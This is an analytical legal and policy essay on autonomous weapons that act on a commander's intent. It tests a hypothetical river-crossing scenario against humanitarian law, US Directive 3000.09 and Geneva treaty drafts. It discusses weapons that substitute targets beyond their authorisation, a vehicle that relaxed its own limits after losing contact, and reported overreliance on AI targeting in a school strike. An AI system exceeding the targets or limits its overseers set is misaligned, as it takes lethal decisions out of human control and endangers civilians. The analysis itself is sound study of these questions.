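Neither side in the main legal debate accepts that an intent order can pass these duties to the weapon. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, places the duties on combatants and the parties to a conflict, not on machines. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) agree in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They wrote it for a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute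 (SIPRI), but the views are their own and not official ICRC policy.

So the weapon at the river cannot fulfil the duty to verify the ferry. It can run a check that a person chose and had good reason to rely on. But if nobody at headquarters thought about ferries, it is hard to name anyone who verified this one.

In roundtable proceedings from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL (2021)), a speaker with links to the Israeli military described precaution as a continuous duty on people who have both the authority and the practical ability to act. After launch, the commander at the river still has the authority to stop the weapon but may have no radio link. Without a link, on this view, the commander does nothing wrong by not sending a recall at 03:00, and any fault lies in the decision at 02:00 to launch a weapon that nobody could recall.

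Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits its target profile. The American paper argues that activation alone might not be an attack. Another view is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target.

If the attack under an intent order begins at launch, the commander's assessment has to cover everything the weapon may strike before 06:00. If it begins when the weapon selects the ferry at 04:10, no person decides upon that attack at the time, and it is unclear who has the duties in Article 57. Supporters of intent orders therefore have a reason to prefer the earlier start, even though it gives the commander much more to assess.

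### Military advantage in the circumstances at the time

Article 52(2) of the Protocol defines which objects an attacker may target. An object has to pass two tests:

- by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action;
- destroying, capturing or neutralising it "in the circumstances ruling at the time" offers a definite military advantage.

"Purpose" means the use the enemy intends for the object, not the attacker's reason for destroying it. The attacker's reason matters for the second test, because whether a strike brings an advantage depends on the surrounding circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not strike an object whose destruction no longer offers a definite military advantage. Their example is a house, which stops being a military objective when enemy forces stop using it.

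This seems to support intent orders, because a weapon that has no information about why the crossing matters cannot detect that the advantage has gone. But the legal idea of military advantage is broader than the purpose of one order. Once the bridging vehicles withdraw at 03:00, destroying them no longer helps to close this crossing, but it still leaves the enemy with fewer bridges for the next river. That would normally be advantage enough, and the law of war does not protect military equipment just because it is retreating. The pursuit may therefore be lawful even if it is pointless from the commander's point of view.

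The ferry is different because it is a civilian object that becomes a military objective only through its use. It may be a lawful target while it carries ammunition and stop being one when the enemy returns it to the town. Boulanin and colleagues make much the same distinction. They accept that a user can sometimes assume, at activation, that everything fitting the target profile will be a military objective, if the profile covers only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. They reject that assumption for a bridge unless people also control its surroundings in real time, and the same reasoning applies to the ferry.

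Purpose matters most for proportionality. Suppose a strike on the vehicles would probably injure several people in a nearby house. That harm might not be excessive while an enemy brigade is waiting to cross. If the brigade turns back, the vehicles are still a military objective, but destroying them achieves less, and the same injuries may be excessive.

### The six duties at the river crossing

The table applies each duty to the crossing. The intent-following weapon has both kinds of latitude unless the entry says otherwise.

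| Duty | Literal weapon | Intent-following weapon | What people must decide before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify the target | Checks that an object looks like a bridging vehicle | Does the same for listed vehicles; for the ferry, has to work out what it is carrying | Which objects are military, how recent the evidence is, and how many sensor errors are tolerable |
| Choose means that limit harm | Uses the munition and approach it was given | May choose a smaller munition or a better moment | Which weapon to send, and whether to use one that people can recall |
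| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | Applies a fixed rule, such as no strike within 200 metres of a civilian vehicle | Can compare expected harm with the current value of the strike | How much harm is acceptable, and for what advantage |
| Cancel or suspend | Stops for a recall or a preset abort rule | Can also stop when the strike has lost its point (latitude to refrain is enough) | Which changes must stop the attack, and who will be able to notice them |
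| Warn civilians | Gives no warning unless programmed to | Might broadcast one before attacking | Whether to warn, whom, and how long they need to get away |
| Choose the less harmful objective | Has only the listed targets | Might find a safer alternative | Which alternatives offer a similar advantage |

Verification is much harder for the ferry than for the vehicles. The American paper lists three considerations for anyone relying on a machine's classification: how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what the other available information indicates, and how urgent the decision is. A low error rate is not enough if civilian objects greatly outnumber military ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 boat trips carry enemy supplies, and the weapon flags 95% of those trips and 5% of the civilian ones. For every 100 trips, it will flag an average of 9.5 supply trips and 4.5 civilian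 trips, so about a third of the trips it flags are civilian.

Article 52(3) of the Protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. The article sets no percentage, but a one-in-three chance of sinking a civilian boat surely counts as doubt. The same sensor would do far better on a closed military road, which has few civilian vehicles to mistake for bridging vehicles.

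It is also easier to warn civilians about targets that people have considered in advance. A commander who knows about the ferry could tell the town the day before that boats carrying military supplies after dark are liable to attack, so that families can stay off them. If the weapon adds the ferry to its targets at 04:10, it can only give a warning itself, perhaps by loudspeaker, to passengers who may already be midway across the river. The law allows an attacker to omit a warning when circumstances do not permit one, but it would be odd for a commander to rely on that exception when the only obstacle was that nobody had considered the ferry.

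The duty to choose the less harmful objective is the best legal argument for giving a weapon latitude to substitute targets. Suppose the weapon finds that it can stop the ferry by blocking a track to the landing that has nobody near it. A weapon confined to its list could not do that, even if its listed target stood next to an occupied house. Article 57(3) applies only "when a choice is possible", and wider latitude gives the weapon more options to choose from.

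Someone still has to judge whether blocking the track offers a similar military advantage, and whether the town needs it for ambulances. A commander who has a map could make both judgments before launch and list the track as an approved alternative. The weapon would then choose between two objectives that people had already assessed. This works only if someone notices the track beforehand, but it gives much of the benefit without letting the weapon add a target of its own.

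### The American and Red Cross positions

The United States says in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the key issue is ensuring that machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. It argues that weapons that do so also carry out a commander's intention to obey the law and spare civilians.

In its 2019 paper, the United States considered how a commander can comply with the law without knowing the specific target at activation, as with a defensive system that fires at incoming rockets or a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The commander can comply with distinction by intending to attack only military objectives and using a weapon that reliably selects them. For proportionality, the commander assesses before activation whether the risk to civilians would be excessive. Warnings, monitoring and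 self-deactivation can reduce that risk.

The Law of War Manual sets the standard for judging such decisions. As the paper summarises it, commanders must make a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time, because information in war is often poor. The Department of Defense used similar words when it announced an updated version of the manual. In Geneva, the United States (2020) reaffirmed its earlier papers, and in a 2024 submission it again maintained that existing law provides the framework for autonomous weapons.

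This argument is persuasive for rockets, since nothing civilian looks much like an incoming rocket. A heavy lorry can set off an anti-tank mine just as a tank can, so the mine's lawful use depends on the commander placing it where civilians will not drive. In both examples the commander has chosen the class of target, and the machine needs no information about the wider operation. The 2018 paper points out that a machine need not be programmed to make law-of-war assessments, such as whether a target is a military objective.

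A weapon that adds the ferry to its targets does need to make something like that assessment, because the commander has not classified the ferry and its status depends on its use. So the American papers support giving a reliable weapon a narrow task more clearly than they support letting it substitute targets. The 2019 paper also warns that a weapon developed to strike identified targets may cause unexpected problems if its users let it find unknown ones. A commander could create that problem at the river just by rewriting the order.

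One American answer is that a stretch of land can itself be a military objective. The papers would let a commander direct an autonomous weapon against such an area, much as commanders direct artillery. The 300 metres around the crossing might qualify, but an attack there would still have to be proportionate, and the ferry landing is a kilometre away.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) starts from the need for human control over weapons and the use of force, for legal and ethical reasons. Boulanin and colleagues set out the legal side of this concern as three problems:

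- **Numbers.** Proportionality compares unlike things, civilian lives and military advantage, and people have to judge their value. Sensors and software supply measurements, which can inform that judgment but cannot replace it.
- **Context.** Whether a target is lawful can change between programming and launch, and again between launch and the strike.
- **Predictability.** People can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee them. That is especially difficult if the weapon goes on learning after activation.

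The ICRC reportedly has serious doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law in most circumstances. Its doubts are greatest about using them in changeable surroundings, over large areas and for long periods.

The commander set the limit while thinking of vehicle crews and a nearby house, and made no judgment about a ferry full of families. So supporters of autonomy cannot resolve the first problem just by replying that a number in the software records a person's judgment.

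Both positions allow some judgment before launch, but they differ on how long that judgment remains valid. The disagreement may not be purely legal. Boulanin and colleagues found that some experts expect better technology to solve these problems and reduce the control users need to exercise. Others think the law requires people to make the judgments regardless of the technology. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) concluded that how far existing law limits these weapons was still open to debate or underexplored in certain key respects. A commander therefore cannot point to a settled rule that permits or forbids sinking the ferry on the basis of an intent order.

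### Limits on target, time, area and supervision

Boulanin and colleagues found that the two camps nevertheless agree on some practical measures. Users should control the weapon's parameters, such as its targets, operating time and area, and its surroundings, for example by using it only where there are no civilians. They should also supervise the weapon and have a way to intervene. These measures are meant to give users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and let them limit those effects as the law requires.

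These measures can partly compensate for one another. A weapon that attacks only incoming missiles needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles, and a weapon in an empty stretch of sea can operate for longer than one beside a town. But Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat. They think that, except in the most static and predictable settings, people would need to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene.

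At the crossing, a literal order for one hour over 300 metres of river covers 0.3 kilometre-hours. An intent order for four hours over two kilometres covers 8, about 27 times as much. This measure is crude, because a busy ferry landing matters more than an empty bank. But it shows how quickly the commander's task grows, since the commander has to assess before launch everything that might happen in the area and time the order covers.

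Latitude to substitute also loosens the limit on target type, so the other measures matter more. Commanders usually grant it because they expect to lose contact, which removes supervision. Without supervision or a firm limit on target type, a commander would need very tight limits on time and area, and good grounds for thinking that civilians will stay away. The river is a poor place for such an order because it has a road, a bus and a ferry.

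Allowing the weapon to hold fire does not loosen the target limit, because it can strike only the five listed vehicles. The weapon still needs a time limit or a rule for detecting people near the target, in case the commander's assessment goes out of date.

### Can a weapon that knows the purpose cancel better?

The best legal argument for intent orders rests on the duty to cancel. Article 57(2)(b) provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful. Unlike the provisions on the duties to verify and refrain, this one does not specify who must act. Nothing at the river can become apparent to a commander who is out of contact, and the weapon may have the only sensor there. If the weapon also has a description of the strike's purpose, it can detect changes that a fixed target profile would miss.

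In the 2019 paper, the United States suggested that using a reliable autonomous function could itself count as a feasible precaution. Supporters can even argue that if a purpose-aware weapon cancels bad attacks more reliably than a literal one, the duty to choose less harmful means might require commanders to use it. Commanders would then need a legal justification for giving a literal order instead.

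The argument has to show that information about the purpose adds something to simpler safeguards. Four changes at the river test this.

| What changes after launch | Does the law require the attack to stop? | Does the weapon need the purpose to stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicles withdraw, with no civilians near | Probably not, since they remain military equipment | Yes, or an area limit |
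| A bus stops beside the vehicles | Yes, if the expected harm is now excessive | No, if a distance rule covers the bus |
| The enemy brigade turns back, with a few civilians still at risk | Possibly, because the advantage has fallen | Yes, and it also needs news of the brigade |
| The two sides agree a cease-fire | Yes, once it takes effect | No, it needs a message |

In the 2018 paper, the United States said that a strike on authorised targets could be "unintended" if the facts changed significantly between authorisation and attack, and gave a negotiated cease-fire as an example. This is a strong argument against acting on outdated orders. But a weapon could not detect a diplomatic agreement from information about the crossing's purpose, however detailed. It would need a radio, or an order that expired before the cease-fire began.

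Stating the purpose helps most in the brigade case, because the weapon's fixed rules still permit the strike and only the military advantage has changed. As with the supply column that turned back, the benefit depends on whether the weapon can get information about the change.

Letting the weapon respond to such a change also seems to put the weighing of lives against advantage back into the machine. The commander can avoid most of this problem by deciding before launch the greatest civilian harm that the five strikes could justify. The weapon may then use the purpose to lower that limit if the advantage falls, but never to raise it if the advantage rises. A person still sets the limit for every strike, though it also needs an expiry time in case the facts behind it change unnoticed.

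Article 57 restricts attacks but does not require them, so a weapon that wrongly holds fire does not violate it, even if people the strike would have protected die.

The duty to cancel can require stopping an attack on the vehicles, but it cannot justify switching to another target. Attacking the ferry instead would need its own verification and its own judgment about civilian harm.

Staff may also spend less time checking the list at headquarters if they expect a weapon that can cancel its attack to catch mistakes at the river. The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify still applies before launch, and the weapon's camera does not reduce it.

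### The school strike in Minab

Critics of autonomous weapons want people to make these judgments, but human involvement can also fail. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed at least 120 children, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com.

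Independent investigations concluded that the United States carried out the strike with Tomahawk cruise missiles. DeCamp, citing Bloomberg, writes that Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces were responsible. The administration had not admitted responsibility by mid-October.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Anzalone's description of the school as "intentionally targeted" needs careful reading. The mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that those responsible were reckless about a substantial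 risk that it was civilian. This is different from finding that they knew it was a school and meant to kill children.

The Pentagon has not published its own account of the strike. Investigators interviewed service members involved, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the results published. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

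Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists. The New York Times reported in March that preliminary findings pointed to outdated target coordinates. The school building had once stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show a wall between the two by October 2016 at the latest, and a football pitch by 2017. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the target information was out of date, and that users ignored them.

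If those reports are right, children died because nobody verified that the building was still military, even though people had a target list, a chain of command and a warning on the screen. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, so people, not the missile, selected the target. The American paper of 2018 recognises the general danger, noting that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, however much control the operator has over the weapon.

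The Minab strike is not evidence that a more autonomous weapon would have done better. The planners used Project Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, including Palantir's software and Anthropic's Claude model. Officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several failures, along with gaps in the information about the site and cuts to civilian-protection staff. They also described pressure to compile targets quickly. The public record does not establish how much the software contributed to choosing this building. A single strike also cannot show how often people or machines make such errors.

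A statement of intent would probably not have saved the school either. A missile given the purpose "disable the naval headquarters" would still have had coordinates that identified the school as part of the headquarters. A weapon allowed to abort a strike might have done so if it had a camera and could recognise a playground. But the useful information would have been that the building was a school, and a weapon that followed its orders literally could have used that information just as well if it had a rule against striking schools.

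American forces may also have failed in their duty to suspend an attack. Iranian news outlets were calling the building a girls' school by 13:47, more than two hours after the first missiles. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that this reporting gave American forces a chance to reassess before later strikes on the area. Someone in those forces could have read the news and stopped the next launch, whereas the commander at the river was waiting for one weapon to regain its radio link.

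A limit on the age of the evidence might have helped in Minab, but a one-hour time limit on the weapon would not have, because the information was already about ten years out of date at launch. For the river crossing, a limit on the age of the evidence could mean that nobody may launch unless a person has confirmed the five vehicles from an image taken within the past hour, and that a warning of out-of-date information blocks the launch until someone rechecks the target.

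## Checking an intent order against national policy and treaty drafts

An intent order that satisfies the law of war can still break the rules of the armed force that gives it. Governments set their own policies on autonomous weapons, and states are drafting an international text in Geneva that may eventually bind some of them. This section starts with the American policy because it makes the commander's intentions part of the standard.

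### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Paragraph 1.2.a of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the general standard that weapons must let people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. It also requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. Among other things, the weapon must complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

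That sentence has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, the weapon only has to stay within the limits set by the commander's intentions. Suppose the commander wants attacks only before 06:00 and within 300 metres of the crossing. A strike at 05:00 on a vehicle 200 metres from it then complies, even if the enemy's supply column has turned back and the strike is pointless. On the broad reading, the engagement itself has to fit what the commander intended, so this strike does not comply.

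The narrow reading fits the grammar better, and testers can check it. But other parts of the directive support the broad one. Its glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

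### Why both sides can cite the directive

Supporters of intent orders can argue that a weapon that isn't given the purpose of its order cannot reliably engage as the commander intends. They can also note that the glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so designers have reason to prepare for events such as the vehicles' withdrawal. A weapon that stops when it can't engage as intended is also using something very like latitude to refrain.

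Critics can cite the same paragraph for what it omits. It allows a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended to stop or request instructions, but not to achieve the purpose some other way. A weapon that is out of contact can't request instructions, so it has to stop, even though loss of contact is the main reason for wanting an intent order.

The ferry also looks like an unintended engagement, since the commander never had it in mind. Arguing that the commander intended to attack whatever carried the supplies, including the ferry, stretches the definition too far, because a vague enough order would then make almost any strike "intended". So the text supports holding fire much better than it supports choosing a new target.

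The directive sets a limit even on holding fire. According to its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that aborted at any slight uncertainty about its purpose would be hard to defend on this standard.

### Which orders need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these reviews, and neither do certain defensive weapons supervised by an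 operator, such as a ship's system for shooting down missiles.

The table applies these categories to four orders at the river, assuming in each case that the weapon's designers intend it to work only as the order describes.

| Order | Category under the directive | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy these five bridging vehicles | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Destroy these five, but hold fire if a strike would no longer help close the crossing | Semi-autonomous | No |
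| Destroy any bridging vehicle within 300 metres of the crossing | Autonomous | Yes |
| Keep the crossing closed, attacking whatever is necessary | Autonomous | Yes |

The five vehicles probably count as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, while "any bridging vehicle" is only a type of target. The directive does not mention a weapon that spares some of its selected targets because the purpose has lapsed, but such a weapon selects no new targets by sparing them.

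The third order is literal, yet it needs more senior approval than the second, which lets the weapon consider the order's purpose. This is because the directive's categories depend on who selects the targets, and a weapon can consider an order's purpose without selecting targets. This helps supporters who ask only that the weapon be free to refrain from attacking. It also means that a weapon can go without senior review even if no one has examined how well it interprets an order's purpose.

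The categories apply to weapons, though, not to individual orders, so a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review even if the commander uses only the semi-autonomous mode.

Just Security takes the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and it knows of no report that the country has deployed one. However, the directive does not ban these weapons and provides a process for approving them. Just Security thinks Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous.

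### When a weapon chooses a new kind of target

Approval covers only what the officials reviewed, so a modified weapon needs a new review if the changes take it substantially outside the earlier approval. This review takes place before development and again before the weapon enters service. The directive lists changes to the algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets and expected enemy countermeasures.

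Suppose officials approved the river weapon for use against military vehicles. If engineers later wanted it to attack boats, they would need a new review. But if the weapon has latitude to substitute, it might add a boat to its targets by itself at 04:10. The rule covers modified versions of a weapon, and nobody has modified this one, even though its targets have changed in a way that would have required a review if a person had proposed the change.

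Officials could deal with this in three ways:

1. They could treat each new kind of target as a modification. The weapon could then never add one during a mission, because the review comes before a weapon enters service.
2. They could approve a very broad set of targets at the outset, such as "anything carrying enemy supplies". The ferry would then fall within the approval, but the officials would have approved a set that nobody could list or test completely.
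3. They could approve a closed list of classes, such as bridging vehicles, pontoons and landing craft, and let the weapon substitute only within it.

The third is the easiest to reconcile with the rest of the directive. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that testers have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Testers can do that for three classes of military equipment. Under a closed list, the weapon would not stop the ferry, but a commander who wants authority over ferries could request it and have the request examined.

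A field commander cannot widen the approval by writing a broader order. The directive requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, to use weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. They also may not use an exempt defensive weapon for other purposes without specific approval. Anyone judging an intent order should therefore compare its targets with those in the weapon's approval, which may allow less than the software can do.

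The only way to skip the review is a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense, which any of the officials involved can request in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover paragraph 1.2.a, so the weapon would still have to stop or seek input when it could not engage as intended. Commanders would most want new latitude during a war, when the officials would have the least time to consider it.

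### The revision due in September 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. No revised version appears to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 text seems to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service listed that text in March as the latest update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision that it hasn't released.

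A small change in the definitions could greatly affect intent orders. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify what counts as a specific target group, including whether a swarm may hunt the tanks of a formation that has scattered. If the new text allowed that, a weapon could pursue the five bridging vehicles down the road and still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security also calls for the update to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Such an agent might interpret an intent order before any weapon receives a target.

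The Pentagon's public description of its policy is stricter than the policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. In the usual sense, "in the loop" means that a weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. But the directive sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. The official may have meant only that a person decides to launch it. Someone reviewing an intent order should rely on the directive's text rather than the official's description.

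Senators of both parties have been pushing for legal limits. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in the summer.

The directive governs weapons, while the bill's wording on planning would also cover software that turns a commander's purpose into a plan of attack. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not say what the human judgment would look like. A commander who approves an intent order at 02:00 could claim to have supplied it, a critic could reply that nobody exercised any judgment about the ferry, and enacting the bill would not settle the dispute.

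The bill's other provisions may matter more in practice. It would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could not drop them just by revising the directive. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Such reports could show how often weapons misinterpret their orders, which nobody outside the military can now find out.

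Another Senate text, bill S. 4697, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets "previously selected by a human operator", according to GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. The directive's definition is nearly the same but lacks the words "previously" and "human". Adding those words would make it harder to argue that a commander had selected the ferry by stating a purpose.

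Michael Horowitz, who co-proposed the three-part account of meaningful human control, was responsible for updating the directive in 2022 as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions to use force into law. His trust seems reasonable for faults that soldiers notice, such as a weapon missing or exploding early, but it is less reassuring when a weapon reliably carries out a questionable interpretation of its orders.

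### Autonomous Warfare Command

The revision would arrive while the Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The memo that Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command.

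A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly, while "winning the cost exchange". The published wording concerns speed, scale and cost, and does not mention human judgment. The directive still applies to the command, as it does to every combatant command and every other organisation in the department.

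Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an armed service, and the Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment. The same headquarters might then develop a weapon, write the doctrine for its orders and press for its use. The current directive would keep the senior review outside the command, because none of the reviewing officials would belong to it. A revision that moved approval into the command would remove that check, even if the wording on human judgment stayed the same.

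### American and British statements about intent

The United States has also referred to intention abroad, saying in its 2018 paper to the Geneva talks that machines should help carry out commanders' intentions. It used intention there as a test of whether a weapon did what people wanted, and did not propose that a weapon should work out what they wanted. Supporters of intent orders can quote the paper, but a literal weapon that hits exactly the five vehicles on its list also helps carry out an intention. The United States also did not support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

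Britain once defined autonomy in terms of intent. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could choose among courses of action to bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed a machine that followed preset rules as automated, even if it found targets by itself. Britain also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

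Together, the definition and the promise in effect ruled out weapons that follow intent orders. But the promise restricted little in practice, because hardly any machine of the time could meet the definition. A weapon that attacked any bridging vehicle in its area would have counted as autonomous in the United States but not in Britain. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British definition differed from those of most other governments.

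Current British policy appears to rest on *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a Ministry of Defence statement of June 2022. It repeats the promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. The question for an intent order is therefore no longer whether the machine understands intent, as it was under the old definition and which is hard to test, but whether the commander's instructions count as setting those parameters. Instructions that give a list of five vehicles, an area and a deadline surely count, but "Keep the crossing closed" might not, because it leaves the weapon to work out what it may attack.

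### Testing an intent order against the Geneva wording

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of such weapons comply with international law. It lists five measures that states "should" take to provide this judgement and control. The table compares an intent order at the river with each measure.

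| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Latitude to refrain only | Latitude to substitute as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Passes if someone has assessed strikes on the five vehicles | Doubtful, because nobody has assessed the ferry |
| People limit the weapon's effects, for example by target type, duration, area and number of engagements | Passes: five vehicles, one stretch of bank, until 06:00 | Passes on duration and area; target type is open, and the number of engagements is too unless the order caps it |
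| The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | Probably passes | Depends on what counts as a parameter |
| People can deactivate it in time, or it deactivates or destroys itself | Passes if it shuts down at 06:00 | The same |
| It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | Passes | Fails if the ferry is outside the perimeter or back in civilian use |

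The third measure matters most for intent orders. If the mission parameters include a list of targets, adding the ferry is a significant modification, which the draft prohibits. But if the only parameters are "keep the crossing closed until 06:00, within two kilometres", the weapon can sink the ferry without modifying anything. A commander could therefore satisfy the measure by writing a vaguer order, which the drafters can't have wanted. The second measure's limits on target type should prevent this, though the draft does not define how specific a type must be.

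The unmanned vehicle in the Meaningful Human Command story would also have trouble meeting this measure if it were armed. After losing its radio link, it exceeded its commander's 5% limit on delay. Under the December wording, loss of contact does not justify a weapon relaxing its own limits.

The drafters probably did not have in mind weapons with latitude to substitute one target for another. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a widespread working assumption that such weapons only search for things that match an operator's target profile and do not define their own sets of targets. Lawyers then dispute whether the operator, the weapon or both have "selected" the target. If the weapon can add ferries to its set of targets, the assumption fails, and rules written for weapons that only match a profile may not suit it.

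The group changed the December wording in its later texts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses a draft from July 2026. That draft still required human judgement and control and listed specific measures, but it no longer limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored, and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

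The ferry at the river poses the same risk. The ICRC's rule would forbid the weapon to attack the ferry even while it carried ammunition, but would still allow attacks on the bridging vehicles. Of all the proposals in Geneva, this one would most limit the weapon's latitude to substitute targets, since it could switch from one piece of military equipment to another but never to a civilian object. However, an enemy who knew the rule could move supplies on civilian boats without fear of these weapons.

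The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down". The December draft is therefore useful mainly as a stricter test. An order that passes it would probably satisfy what states have since agreed, but an order that fails it has not necessarily broken any rule, because the draft was itself provisional.

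States also disagree about what the final report means. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the report's references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. On that interpretation, an intent order only has to comply with the existing law of war.

The report may cover more machines than earlier drafts did. It counts weapons and technological components that are only "operating together" as a lethal autonomous weapon system if the combination can find, select and attack a target by itself. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The looser wording could include parts of a network that only feed information to a weapon. Software at headquarters that translates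 "keep the crossing closed" into an area and a list of targets might then count as part of the weapon system, and states might have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons. That would be sensible, because the translation can determine whether the ferry is a possible target at all.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

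Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

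Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, and much of the account concerns closed meetings, but it gives specific wording. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had wanted it within a year. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. neither phrase was in the text.

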